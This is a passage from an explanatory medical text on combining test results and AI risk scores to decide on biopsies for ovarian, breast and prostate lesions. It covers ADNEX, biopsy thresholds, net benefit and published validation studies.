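Clinicians usually combine the results by judgement, by a fixed rule, or with a model fitted to past patients. Few multiply ratios at the bedside. Ovarian masses are a good case for comparing these approaches because researchers have tested all three on them. *Diagnostic accuracy of ultrasound models for assessment of ovarian tumors* (Lems, Koch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 99 studies of 42,496 tumours.

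| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's own judgement | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Simple Rules, with judgement for unclear cases | 88.6% | 91.0% |
| ADNEX, positive from a 10% risk | 92.7% | 78.4% |
| ADNEX, positive from a 20% risk | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| Risk of Malignancy Index, cut-off 200 | 69.7% | 90.5% |

The Simple Rules are a checklist of five ultrasound features that suggest a benign mass and five that suggest cancer. ADNEX is a fitted model. The Risk of Malignancy Index is an older formula that multiplies the blood level of CA-125, a tumour marker, by points for menopause and for ultrasound findings. Doubling the CA-125 therefore doubles the index, whatever the scan shows. This probably gives the marker too much influence and may be one reason the index performs worst.

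Judgement does very well in this table, but in 16 of the 27 studies of it, every examiner was an expert. Lems and colleagues recommend ADNEX where a hospital wants a method that doesn't depend on the operator's expertise. Judgement needs long experience, ideally with feedback on how past cases turned out, but it can take account of anything the examiner notices. Its main drawback is that nobody can check how the examiner weighed the findings, so if the examiner counts one twice, the notes won't show the error.

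A fixed rule needs only agreed cut-offs, so it is easy to teach and audit. The simplest rules recommend a biopsy if any result is suspicious, or only if all of them are. Among the 1,000 men above, the "any" rule would find 279 of the 300 cancers and lead to biopsies in 231 men without cancer. The "all" rule would find 243 cancers and lead to 126 such biopsies, while MRI alone would find 270 and lead to 210. Both rules perform worse because the tests are not independent. If they were, the "any" rule would miss about five cancers instead of 21, and the "all" rule would lead to about 44 biopsies in men without cancer instead of 126.

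Rules also discard detail, since a barely suspicious scan counts the same as an alarming one. Some cannot classify every patient. *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* (Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a British study, reports that the Simple Rules were inconclusive for 120 of 799 women, including 15 of the 49 with ovarian cancer. A hospital therefore needs a plan for unclear cases before it adopts such a rule. Having an expert judge those cases, the hybrid in the second row of the table, performs about as well as having an expert judge every case.

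A fitted model needs the most data, from a large group of patients with every input recorded and a known outcome. It keeps the detail that rules lose, gives a probability, and can account for overlap between the inputs. It cannot use anything outside its list of inputs, and its probabilities can be wrong in a new hospital for the reasons already given. Stockholm3 and the prostate decision-support model of Sushentsev and colleagues are both fitted models.

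### A fixed rule for young women with a breast lump

Most breast lumps in young women are benign, yet many of these women have a biopsy. *Reducing Benign Breast Biopsies in Women Aged 35 Years or Younger* (Sharma, Baldwin and Hendry, 2026) examines a rule for sparing some of them the procedure at a large NHS breast unit in Leeds. A woman could skip the biopsy only if she was 35 or younger, the clinician had graded the ultrasound U2 (benign) or U3 (indeterminate or probably benign), and an AI program called KOIOS had graded the lump as benign from still images.

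The team applied the rule retrospectively to 151 lumps in 142 women aged 35 or younger. The rule would have avoided 87 biopsies, or 58%. All 87 lumps were benign, and all five cancers would still have been biopsied. In 67 of the 87 cases, the software gave a clear result but the clinician was unsure and had chosen U3, a grade that normally leads to a biopsy in Britain.

Every lump in the study was biopsied, which makes the reference standard unusually complete. It also means that nobody has tested what happens when such women go home without a biopsy. The unit did not collect data on lumps it chose not to biopsy under its existing policy, mainly benign-looking ones in women under 25, so the results do not describe everyone who attends the clinic.

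The rule kept all five cancers, but five are too few to prove much about its sensitivity. A rule with a true sensitivity of 80% would keep all five in 33% of studies this size (0.8⁵), and one with a true sensitivity of 50% would do so in about 3%. Sharma and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 47.8% to 100%. To raise the lower limit to 95%, a study would need 72 cancers with no misses. At the rate seen in Leeds, that would take about 2,200 lumps in women of this age, or more than five years of the unit's biopsies.

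The 87 benign results are also less reassuring than they look, because the upper confidence limit for cancer in that group is 4.2%, higher than the 3.3% rate among all 151 lumps. The rule does seem to do better than chance, since picking 87 of the 151 lumps at random would avoid all five cancers only about 1% of the time. But it is unclear how much of that is due to the AI. If the clinicians had already graded all five cancers as suspicious, those lumps would have gone to biopsy without it.

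Figures for the whole study, which included women up to 45, give some indication of what the software adds. The clinicians graded six of the 32 cancers U2 or U3. The published totals imply that the software graded five or six of those six as suspicious, compared with about 24% of the benign lumps with the same clinician grades. This gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 3.5 to 4.2, close to the software's ratio of 4.0 for all lumps. Its evidence therefore seems to overlap very little with the clinicians' in this setting, unlike in the invented MRI example. Six cancers are too few to rely on, but the result is a good reason to measure overlap before assuming that it is large. The two also had different information, since the clinicians scanned the women live, while the software had only still images and a radiologist's outline of the lump.

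Sharma and colleagues take the modest agreement between clinicians and software as a sign that the two were not duplicating each other. This is weaker evidence, because two readers with different cut-offs will often disagree even if they react to the same features. The overlap shows only when the cancers and the benign lumps are examined separately.

### ADNEX, and what CA-125 adds to ultrasound

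ADNEX estimates the probability that a mass in or near an ovary is cancer. It is a regression formula, much simpler than software that reads MRI scans, and its inputs are public. Three are clinical: the woman's age, her CA-125 level, and whether the hospital is a specialist cancer centre. The other six come from the ultrasound:

- the largest diameter of the mass
- the proportion of solid tissue
- the number of papillary projections, which are small growths from the wall of a cyst
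- whether the cyst has more than ten compartments
- whether the mass casts acoustic shadows
- whether there is free fluid in the abdomen

The ADNEX model gives separate probabilities for a benign mass, a borderline tumour, stage I ovarian cancer, stage II to IV ovarian cancer, and a cancer that has spread from elsewhere. The overall risk of malignancy is the sum of the last four. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers used data from 5,909 patients, all of whom had surgery, at 24 centres in ten countries.

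Regression estimates the weights of all the inputs together, so the weight on CA-125 reflects what the marker adds when the other eight inputs stay the same. The words "given the MRI result" serve the same purpose in the formula for prostate cancer. A second version of ADNEX leaves CA-125 out, so researchers can compare the two versions to see how much the marker contributes.

CA-125 is a useful test on its own. In ROCkeTS its AUC was 0.80, and 55% of women with ovarian cancer had a level above 87 IU/mL, compared with 11% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 5. After ultrasound, CA-125 adds almost nothing to the decision about whether a mass is malignant. In *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues (2020) tested the score with and without CA-125 on the same 4,905 patients and found an AUC of 0.94 both times. At cut-offs that detected 90%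 of cancers, specificity was 86.6% with CA-125 and 85.7% without, so the blood test would prevent about one false alarm per 100 women with a benign mass. This is probably because the cancers that raise CA-125 most are advanced, and many of those can already be recognised on the scan by solid tissue and free fluid.

One weakness of this comparison is that CA-125 results were missing for 53% of the patients, so the analysts had to estimate them statistically. The models ranked in the same order among women who had surgery, for whom far fewer results were missing, which makes a serious distortion less likely. Barreñada and colleagues pooled other validation studies and also found the same AUC, 0.93, with and without CA-125. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, though, the AUC was 0.93 with CA-125 and 0.91 without.

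If the marker does help, it probably helps older women most. CA-125 can rise during menstruation and in benign conditions, which makes it harder to interpret before the menopause. *Diagnostic Added-Value of Serum CA-125 on the IOTA Simple Rules* describes an earlier study in which CA-125 had an AUC of 0.63 before the menopause and 0.92 after it. The researchers still concluded that the test was unnecessary once a model included the ultrasound findings. An Italian team, however, found that adding CA-125 to the Simple Rules was cost-effective for postmenopausal women.

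CA-125 is much more useful for working out which kind of cancer a woman has. In Van Calster's study, adding it raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.81 for distinguishing stage II to IV ovarian cancer from stage I, and from 0.66 to 0.78 for distinguishing stage II to IV ovarian cancer from a cancer that had spread from elsewhere. These distinctions can change which further tests and which operation she needs. Van Calster and colleagues therefore suggest running ADNEX without CA-125 during the scan, and ordering the blood test only if the risk is high.

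### How well ADNEX holds up in ordinary hospitals

Most of the validation evidence comes from specialist centres, and much of it is weak. Barreñada and colleagues found 47 studies with 17,007 tumours and rated about nine in ten of the validations at high risk of bias. Only four studies checked calibration.

Two large studies from 2026 are closer to everyday practice. In one of them, ROCkeTS, sonographers who were not doctors did most of the scans. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.89. At a 10% cut-off, it identified 41 of the 46 women with ovarian cancer who had a result, with a specificity of 75%. Sensitivity fell to 75% when borderline tumours and other cancers were also counted as targets. The Risk of Malignancy Index, at the NHS cut-off, identified only 43% of the ovarian cancers, though with far fewer false alarms.

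Karlsen, Dreisler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*, studied 966 patients in Denmark. At general hospitals and clinics, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.88, but the 10% cut-off caught only 32 of 44 malignant or borderline tumours. When a clinician's notes did not mention a feature such as solid tissue or free fluid, the researchers recorded it as absent. This would tend to lower the estimated risk and may explain some of the missed tumours. A hospital that fills in ADNEX from old notes could easily make the same error.

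ADNEX often gives risks that are too low for women who are likely to have surgery. It underestimated risk in ROCkeTS, and slightly in Denmark for predictions between 5% and 20%. The error was larger in a group of surgical patients in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules, the ADNEX Model*, where the calibration figures imply that a predicted risk of 10% meant a true risk of about 20%. In Van Calster's study, the model overestimated risk for women whose doctors chose to monitor the mass. The developers had no such women in their data, which would explain the error.

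Opinion in Britain is divided on whether to use ADNEX routinely. NICE's *Tests in secondary care to identify people at high risk* (2025) found too little evidence to recommend this in NHS hospitals. Sundar and colleagues, who published results for premenopausal women in January 2026, argue that ADNEX should become the NHS standard for these women, along with training and quality checks. Their case for replacing the Risk of Malignancy Index looks strong on sensitivity, but hospitals would have to handle many more referrals. There is less evidence for measuring CA-125 and doing an ultrasound together from the start. *Ovarian Cancer* (Gill, 2026), a health minister's written answer to the UK Parliament, said that NICE had looked for evidence on this and found none. NICE's guideline still recommends measuring CA-125 first for women aged 40 and over.

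### When to depart from a rule or model

A clinician has good reason to depart from a score when she knows something important that it leaves out. Sharma and colleagues list several such facts for young women with a breast lump, including a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, a known genetic predisposition, a lump that is growing, and suspicious findings in the armpit. Their rule uses none of these. A biopsy is still the sensible decision for a 31-year-old who meets all three of the rule's conditions but whose lump has doubled in size.

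ADNEX's developers deliberately left out blood flow and irregular cyst walls because examiners judge them subjectively. An experienced examiner who sees strong blood flow in a mass therefore has information that the formula lacks. But blood flow probably tends to accompany solid tissue, which the formula includes, so the examiner should raise the estimated risk by less than blood flow alone would suggest.

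It is much harder to justify adjusting a score for something it already includes, such as the woman's age or the size of the mass in ADNEX. The same caution applies to local prevalence, because ADNEX's input for the type of hospital already accounts for part of the difference in prevalence between specialist and general centres. Anyone who also applies the prevalence correction should first check the model's predictions against local outcomes.

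Clinicians should sometimes disregard the score altogether. For example, an image-analysis program may give a meaningless score for a scan distorted by a metal hip. Adjusting such a score would wrongly treat it as evidence.

It is uncertain whether these adjustments improve decisions on average. Lems and colleagues compared judgement with models, but did not examine what happens when clinicians adjust a model's output. A clinician who adjusts a score should at least record the reason and the revised probability before the biopsy result arrives, so that the hospital can later check whether such adjustments helped.

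### A working procedure

The steps below use the example of the 64-year-old with a PSA of 6 and a PI-RADS grade of 3, and assume that his AI risk score comes from the MRI alone.

1. List what has gone into each number. His score contains the MRI images. His PI-RADS grade contains the same images and perhaps the radiologist's knowledge of his PSA. His PSA density contains the PSA and a volume measured on the MRI.

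2. Do not count an input again if it is already inside a score. Suppose a woman has an ADNEX risk of 10%, calculated with a CA-125 of 120 IU/mL. A doctor who remembers that a high CA-125 has a likelihood ratio of 5 and multiplies the odds by it would arrive at 36%. The correct figure is still 10%. If a well-calibrated model already includes the PI-RADS grade, the PSA density and the image score, its output is the combined probability, and there is nothing left to multiply.

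3. Choose a starting probability and check what it already reflects. In the pooled figures, 11% of cases graded PI-RADS 3 had significant cancer. If the urologist starts from 11%, she has used the MRI grade and must not apply a ratio for it as well. The same applies to referrals. Women entered ROCkeTS because of a raised CA-125 or an abnormal scan, so the 5.7% who had ovarian cancer are a starting point that already includes those findings. Family doctors may also use a risk model that combines CA-125 with age, such as the one in *CA125 and age-based models for ovarian cancer detection in primary care*. A hospital that starts from that model's percentage has already used the marker.

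4. Multiply the odds by the score's likelihood ratio among patients with the same imaging result. The best source is a local audit of men with PI-RADS 3 who had both a score and a biopsy.

5. If nobody knows that ratio, try the extremes. When the score agrees with the scan, the true ratio will usually lie between 1, meaning that the score adds nothing, and its stand-alone value. With a suspicious score whose stand-alone ratio is 4, the man's probability would be somewhere between 11% and 33%. If the urologist would recommend a biopsy at both figures, or at neither, the exact ratio does not matter. If her advice would change between them, she needs better data or a fitted model before the score can settle the question.

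6. Consider what is still missing, such as a known genetic mutation or a brother who died of prostate cancer. Adjust for it only if no earlier step has included it, and record the probability before and after the change.

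## Deciding whether to biopsy

The urologist may only be able to narrow the 64-year-old's risk of significant cancer to a range, such as 11% to 33%. Whether either figure justifies a biopsy depends on how much worse it would be to miss a significant cancer than to biopsy a man who doesn't have one. The biopsy threshold expresses that judgement as the probability above which the expected benefit of a biopsy exceeds the expected harm.

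### Deriving the threshold

Let H be the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. It includes the side effects of the procedure and, for some men, the diagnosis of a cancer that would never have troubled them. Let M be the harm of missing a significant cancer, meaning what the man loses because his doctors find it later or not at all. If his probability of significant cancer is p, skipping the biopsy costs him p × M on average, and having it costs him (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

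p ÷ (1 − p) = H ÷ M

The odds at the threshold are therefore the harm of an unnecessary biopsy divided by the harm of a missed cancer. If a man thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, his threshold odds are 1 to 9, which is a risk of 10%. His threshold would be 20% if he thought it four times as bad, and 5% if he thought it 19 times as bad.

Few people can state such a ratio when asked, but there are indirect ways to elicit it. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, the doctor rates, from 0 to 100, the regret of failing to give necessary treatment and the regret of giving unnecessary treatment. Ratings of 90 and 10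 would also give a threshold of 10%.

The threshold also depends on how much early treatment helps. If finding the cancer now adds little to a man's life expectancy, M is small and his threshold should be higher. A man of 50 with school-age children may reasonably want a biopsy at 5%, and a man of 78 with heart failure may decline one at 25%. Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable for anyone to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, which tests a model based on MRI and PSA, evaluates thresholds of 20% to 30% and suggests higher ones for men with other serious illnesses or a limited life expectancy. For these men, the higher thresholds seem easier to defend than a 20% limit, since many would not live long enough to benefit from treatment.

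If the threshold for biopsy is 10%, the 64-year-old meets it whether the risk is 11% or 33%. If the threshold is 20%, the decision depends on which figure is used.

### Net benefit

A threshold can also help a hospital choose between ways of selecting patients for biopsy. Net benefit counts the significant cancers that a strategy finds and subtracts the unnecessary biopsies, after converting them into the same unit:

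net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients assessed and t is the biopsy threshold. A true positive is a biopsy that finds significant cancer, and a false positive is one that finds harmless cancer or none. At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives offset one true positive. Biopsying nobody has a net benefit of zero, and a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven significant cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies.

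Unlike the AUC, net benefit penalises poor calibration. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a poorly calibrated model puts a man's risk at 4% when it is actually 40%, so he does not have a biopsy.

### A model tested against real biopsy decisions

The prostate decision-support model of Sushentsev and colleagues is a good case for this calculation because they published full biopsy counts. The model combines the PI-RADS grade, the AI imaging score and the PSA density. Of the 770 training cases, 527 came from British hospitals in the PAIR-1 study and 243 from the international PRIME trial. All 252 validation cases came from PAIR-1.

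Teams of doctors at six British hospitals had sent 137 of the 252 men for biopsy. The biopsies found significant cancer in 79 men. Of the other 58, 17 had grade group 1 cancer and 41 had no cancer. The researchers then worked out what would have happened at two cut-offs on the model's score. The table gives net benefit per 100 men assessed.

| Strategy | Biopsies | Significant cancers | Other results | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
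|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual care | 137 | 79 | 58 | 28.8 | 25.6 |
| First AI setting | 109 | 78 | 31 | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| Stricter AI setting | 91 | 75 | 16 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

For the first AI setting at a threshold of 10%, the calculation is 78 − (31 ÷ 9), which gives 74.6 cancers in 252 men, or 29.6 per 100 men. The gain over actual care looks small in this unit but is easier to picture in biopsies. Compared with actual care, the first setting spares 27 men an unnecessary biopsy and misses one cancer. At this threshold, missing one cancer is as bad as doing nine unnecessary biopsies, so the net gain is equivalent to sparing 18 of the 252 men an unnecessary biopsy.

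The first setting has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 10% and the stricter one at 20%, so the two are equal somewhere in between. When one strategy omits some of the biopsies another would do, their net benefits are equal at the threshold that matches the cancer rate among the men no longer biopsied. Moving from the first setting to the stricter one avoids 18 biopsies and misses three more cancers, so those two are equal at about 17% (3 ÷ 18). Moving from actual care to the first setting avoids 28 biopsies and misses one more cancer, so those two are equal at about 4%.

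The best strategy for a man depends on how much worse he thinks a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. If he thinks it is more than 27 times as bad, he is better off with the doctors' original decisions. If he puts the ratio between 5 and 27, he should prefer the first AI setting, and if he puts it below 5, the stricter one. Most men whose thresholds fall in the range that Vickers and colleagues consider reasonable would prefer the first setting. A hospital that adopted the stricter setting for everyone would be imposing a threshold above 17% on men who may not know about it.

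The boundaries are very uncertain because they depend on so few cancers. The 95% confidence interval is 4% to 41% for 3 out of 18, and almost zero to 18% for 1 out of 28. Given these data, the stricter setting could be the better choice for most men or for hardly any.

### What the AI changed

The supplement by Sushentsev and colleagues lists the men by PI-RADS grade. Together with the main results, it shows which biopsies the model would have ruled out.

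| PI-RADS grade | Men | Significant cancers found | Biopsies in actual care | First AI setting | Stricter AI setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 128 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 4 | 27 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 39 | 22 | 39 | 39 | 32 |
| 5 | 58 | 52 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

Of the 28 biopsies that the first setting avoids, 13 were in men with a clear MRI. A hospital could avoid those 13 without AI by biopsying only men graded PI-RADS 3 or higher. That rule leads to 124 biopsies and finds 78 cancers, as many as the first AI setting finds. The model improves on the rule by clearing 15 of the 27 men with PI-RADS 3 without missing any of the four cancers among them. Clearing 15 of the 27 at random would miss none of the four cancers only about 3% of the time, so the model probably does better than chance in this group, although four cancers are limited evidence.

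The stricter setting is close to another simple rule, biopsying only PI-RADS grades 4 and 5. That rule would need 97 biopsies and find 74 cancers, compared with 91 and 75 for the model. The model still does better, but by much less than the comparison with actual care suggests. Under the stricter setting, only one of the 27 men with the same PI-RADS grade as the 64-year-old would have had a biopsy, and three of the four cancers in that group would have been missed.

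The researchers emphasise other measures. Grade selectivity, the number of significant cancers found for each grade group 1 cancer, rises from 4.6 in actual care to 7.8 and then 12.5. Biopsy efficiency, the number of significant cancers found for each biopsy that finds no significant cancer, rises from 1.4 to 2.5 and then 4.7. Neither ratio includes a penalty for missed cancers. Biopsying only the 58 men with PI-RADS 5 would give the highest efficiency, 8.7, but would miss 27 of the 79 cancers. Its net benefit at a 10% threshold would be 20.4 per 100 men, much worse than actual care.

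The same problem affects some results from this year's European urology congress. EMJ's *EAU 2026* (2026) covers a retrospective study by Sighinolfi and colleagues in which two expert and three less experienced radiologists graded prostate scans, then graded them again 45 days later with an AI report. With a cut-off of PI-RADS 3, average selectivity rose from 3.9 to 5.1 and efficiency from 1.7 to 2.0. Combining PI-RADS with PSA density improved the ratios both with and without the AI. The less experienced radiologists gained most and reached the experts' level of efficiency, which is the most useful finding for a hospital short of specialists. But EMJ doesn't report how many cancers were missed, so readers can't calculate the net benefit from its figures. The radiologists also always used the AI on their second reading, so some of the improvement could be due to having seen the scans before.

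### Testing the study

Because the study was retrospective, no doctor acted on the model's output. Sushentsev and colleagues suggest two follow-up studies. One would run the model in the background while doctors decide without it. The other would be a randomised trial that compares teams with and without the AI report and follows the men who skip a biopsy.

The study counts all 115 men who never had a biopsy as free of significant cancer, which is the partial verification problem again. If their true rate were the 7% that the American Urological Association gives for clear scans, about eight of them would have it. The assumption hardly affects the comparison between the three strategies, since these men would not have a biopsy under any of them. But it biases the results against any strategy that involves biopsying more men with clear scans. One benchmark in the study was to biopsy men with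 PI-RADS 3 or higher, or a PSA density of at least 0.15. This would have led to 144 biopsies, about 20 of them in men with clear scans. Roughly 11 of those 20 men never had a biopsy, so the study assumes that theirs would have been unnecessary.

The patients were also easier to classify than most. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that PAIR-1 included only men whose MRI report and biopsy agreed, or who had no biopsy because their MRI was clear. The study left out men with poor scans and men who had declined a recommended biopsy. As a result, 90% of the men with PI-RADS 5 had significant cancer, compared with 70% in the association's pooled figures. Two radiologists also reviewed every PI-RADS grade, the model's most important input, before it went into the model. That input would be worse in a hospital with less reliable grades.

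A bigger worry is how the researchers chose the two cut-offs. They fixed the model before the test, but they define each setting by the share of the 252 men in whom it finds significant cancer, 31% or 30%, and do not report choosing the cut-offs on the training data. A hospital doesn't yet know which new patients have cancer, so it has to pick a cut-off in advance and accept whatever detection rate follows. When Giganti and colleagues used an earlier version of the imaging software with one fixed cut-off at six hospitals, its specificity ranged from 83% at one to 23% at another. Five of the six had also supplied training cases for the decision-support model, so a new hospital might see even larger differences.

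Sushentsev and 15 of the 24 co-authors declare ties to Lucida Medical as employees, consultants, shareholders or recipients of travel money. The company also funded PAIR-1. Although these ties are no reason to doubt the counts, they are a good reason to want a trial by people with no financial interest in the company, especially as small choices about cut-offs and benchmarks affect the result so much.

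It is harder to say whether the four missed cancers mattered. One, which both settings missed, was a 4 mm grade group 2 tumour in a man with a clear MRI and a PSA density of 0.09. The other three were in men with PI-RADS 3, and none measured more than 6 mm in a biopsy core. None of the four had the microscopic patterns that suggest aggressive disease. Sushentsev and colleagues argue that such men would probably come to no harm in the medium term, citing the high 15-year survival in ProtecT, a British trial that compared monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy for localised prostate cancer. They concede that such small tumours are difficult to grade reliably.

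Net benefit treats all significant cancers as equally important, but the calculation can be adjusted to reflect their argument. If the three extra cancers that the stricter setting misses were only half as important as the average significant cancer, that setting would become better at a threshold of 9% instead of 17%, and many more men should then prefer it. The case for using the model is also stronger if a diagnosis of grade group 1 cancer is worse for a man than a benign biopsy result, since the two settings would have spared 7 and 11 men that diagnosis.

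### What a deferred biopsy requires

A man who skips a biopsy because of his score may still have cancer, so M depends partly on how soon his doctors would find it. With good follow-up, they would find the cancer later instead of missing it, which lowers M and allows a higher threshold. A hospital that cannot guarantee this follow-up should not use the higher threshold.

Sushentsev and colleagues suggest a PSA test every three months for, say, three years, with a low threshold for repeating the MRI. They accept that this would increase demand for scans, which offsets some of the savings from fewer biopsies. There is no generally accepted schedule for this monitoring.

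The best evidence on deferring biopsy concerns men with a negative MRI. In PROKOMB, a German study that the American Urological Association describes, 286 of 593 men had a negative MRI. Doctors advised these 286 men to put off the biopsy and have regular PSA tests and examinations, with another MRI or a biopsy if their risk seemed to rise. Twenty-five had a biopsy straight away, and four significant cancers were found. Another 44 had a biopsy over the next three years, and seven more were found. Nobody developed metastatic disease, though three years is a short follow-up for prostate cancer.

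This is reassuring for men with PI-RADS 1 or 2, but both AI settings mostly defer biopsies in men with something visible on the scan. The first setting would leave 15 men with PI-RADS 3 to follow-up, and the stricter one would leave 26 with PI-RADS 3 and seven with PI-RADS 4. For these men, the hospital would rely on a schedule that PROKOMB did not test. It should be careful about using the same software to read the repeat scans. The prostate product that Hall covered was less accurate in men under surveillance. Those men had a known cancer, but reading a second scan of a man the software has already cleared also differs from reading a first scan.

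Before the patient leaves the clinic, the urologist should agree the plan with him. The notes should record the date of the next PSA test, the result that would trigger another MRI, and who is responsible for calling him back if he misses an appointment.

### Stockholm3 as an earlier filter

With a better blood test, some men can avoid a biopsy because they are never referred for further investigation. According to AuntMinnie's *Blood-based testing could improve prostate cancer screening with MRI*, the laboratory running Stockholm3 measures PSA first and adds the other proteins and the genetic tests only if PSA is 1.5 ng/mL or higher.

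In the Swedish screening trial STHLM3-MRI, 12,670 men aged 50 to 74 had both a PSA test and a Stockholm3 test. Those with a PSA of at least 3 or a Stockholm3 score of at least 11 went on to either a systematic biopsy or an MRI with biopsies if needed. *Stockholm3-Magnetic Resonance Imaging Population-Based Prostate Cancer Screening Study* (Palsdottir, Micoli and colleagues, 2026) followed all the men through the national cancer register for two years, during which 443 were diagnosed with significant cancer.

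| | PSA of 3 or more | Stockholm3 of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Significant cancers with a positive test | 327 | 400 |
| Significant cancers with a negative test | 116 | 43 |
| False positives | 1,203 | 1,289 |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 89% |

Stockholm3 found 73 more cancers but also gave 86 more false positives. By the same shortcut as before, it has the higher net benefit for anyone whose threshold is below 46%, which is practically everyone. Karolinska Institutet's *New blood test detects more high-risk prostate cancer cases* (2026) says that this comes without more unnecessary follow-up. There was actually about 7% more, but that is a small increase given the extra cancers found.

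Some of these false positives will not lead to a biopsy, because a man with a positive blood test may have an MRI first and stop there if it is clear. An unnecessary MRI does less harm than an unnecessary biopsy, so the threshold for ordering an MRI should be lower, though cost and scanner time limit how low it can be. *The Capio Prostate Cancer Center Model for Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* describes a Stockholm clinic that sent men for MRI at a score of 11 until January 2022, when it raised the cut-off to 15. Among 5,439 men tested before the change, 29% had a score of at least 11 and 19% a score of at least 15, while 35% had a PSA of 3 or more. The higher cut-off would therefore have reduced referrals by about a third compared with the old one, and by nearly half compared with a PSA cut-off of 3.

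The trial has weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the invited men took part, and nearly all of them were of European descent. Men with two negative tests counted as having cancer only if someone diagnosed it within two years, so the trial probably overestimates the sensitivity of both tests. HealthDay (2026) notes that several of the researchers have industry ties. Since nobody yet knows whether finding the extra 73 cancers prevents any deaths, the value of M for these men is partly a guess.

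### Low-suspicion breast lesions

Radiologists grade breast findings on a scale called BI-RADS. Category 3 means a probability of cancer of up to 2% and usually leads to another scan a few months later. Category 4A means a probability of more than 2% and up to 10%, and usually leads to a biopsy. The scale therefore has a built-in biopsy threshold of 2%, which treats a missed breast cancer as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This is far more cautious than any threshold people propose for the prostate. The extra caution may be reasonable because a needle biopsy of the breast is fairly safe and many breast cancers are more dangerous than a small prostate tumour of grade group 2.

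A low biopsy threshold leads to many benign results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a hospital series of 2,433 biopsies, of which 44.5% were for 4A lesions. About 8.8% of those lesions were cancer, so biopsying all 4A lesions is clearly right at a threshold of 2% but slightly worse than biopsying none at 10%. An unnecessary breast biopsy can also discourage women from returning for screening. In a large US analysis, 77% of women returned after a normal result, compared with 67% after a false alarm that led to a biopsy recommendation.

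AI could help by picking out the 4A lesions whose risk is really below 2%. Several of the studies that Wang and colleagues review suggest that this is possible:

- A model that combined ultrasound images with clinical facts moved 59.6% of 4A lesions to a low-risk group, in which 1.5% were cancer.
- Another model, tested at four centres, cleared 4A lesions with a negative predictive value of 98.1%, so 1.9% of the cleared lesions were cancer.
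- A risk calculator called iBRISK divided lesions into ten groups by predicted risk, and the proportion with cancer ranged from 85.9% in the highest to 0.16% in the lowest.

The first two results are only just below the 2% threshold. If the first model cleared 60 of 100 lesions, it would miss 0.9 cancers and prevent 59 unnecessary biopsies, which are worth 1.2 cancers at that threshold. This tiny gain would disappear if the true risk among cleared lesions were 2.5% instead of 1.5%. The study can't rule this out, because a sensitivity of 99.6% in a group of 458 cases means that the model missed only one or two cancers. The lowest iBRISK group is much more convincing, since its cancer rate is less than a tenth of the threshold. The Leeds rule for young women has the same problem as the first two models, because its upper confidence limit of 4.2% is more than twice the BI-RADS threshold.

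Hospitals also differ in what they call 4A. In one multicentre group in the review, 70.9% of 4A lesions were benign, so about 29% were cancer, nearly three times the category's upper limit. A rule for downgrading 4A lesions that is safe where 9% are cancer could be dangerous in that group. Before adopting such a rule, a breast unit should check the cancer rate among its own 4A lesions.

### What the 2026 US urology guideline recommends

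The American Urological Association gives no numerical biopsy threshold. It says doctors and patients may forgo a biopsy for now when the risk of significant cancer is "sufficiently low", and lets them decide what that means. A patient who forgoes a biopsy should know that he may have an undetected cancer and will need follow-up.

The association advises using extra blood or urine markers, such as Stockholm3, only when the result could change the decision. A man with a lump in the prostate or a PSA above 10 will probably need a biopsy regardless of the marker result. If his PSA is only slightly raised, his PSA density is very low, he has no other risk factors and he would like to avoid a biopsy, the association prefers continued screening to another test. The same rule would be sensible for an AI risk score. Before running the software, a hospital can check whether any possible score would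 move the patient across his threshold for biopsy.

In the association's meta-analysis, using such markers would reduce biopsies by 35% and leave 9% of significant cancers undetected. Among 100 men, 30 of whom have significant cancer, that means 35 fewer biopsies and 2.7 missed cancers, so the men who skip the biopsy have an average risk of about 8%. A man who would want a biopsy only if his risk were at least 10% should therefore welcome the extra test, but one whose threshold is 5% should go straight to biopsy. The recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence graded C, the lowest of the guideline's three grades.

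The guideline gives firmer advice for a man whose MRI is clear but whose risk is otherwise high, recommending a systematic biopsy. This fits the threshold model well. In a review of 42 studies, about 9% of men with a clear MRI had significant cancer, so the average man in this group is already close to a 10% threshold, and a high PSA density or a strong family history could easily take him over it. The guideline and the AI model of Sushentsev and colleagues are also most likely to conflict here. At either of its settings, the model would not have selected any of the 128 men with a clear MRI for biopsy, so a urologist who followed it alone would never do the biopsy that the guideline recommends.

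The guideline counts the 64-year-old's PI-RADS 3 MRI as abnormal, and the standard advice is a targeted biopsy. His PSA density of 0.12 makes the case less clear. The association cites a meta-analysis of 72 studies that examined skipping the biopsy when PI-RADS is 3 or lower and the density is also low. A density cut-off of 0.10 avoided 30% of unnecessary biopsies with 97% sensitivity, while a cut-off of 0.15 avoided 48% with 95% sensitivity. He would have a biopsy if the cut-off were 0.10 but not if it were 0.15.

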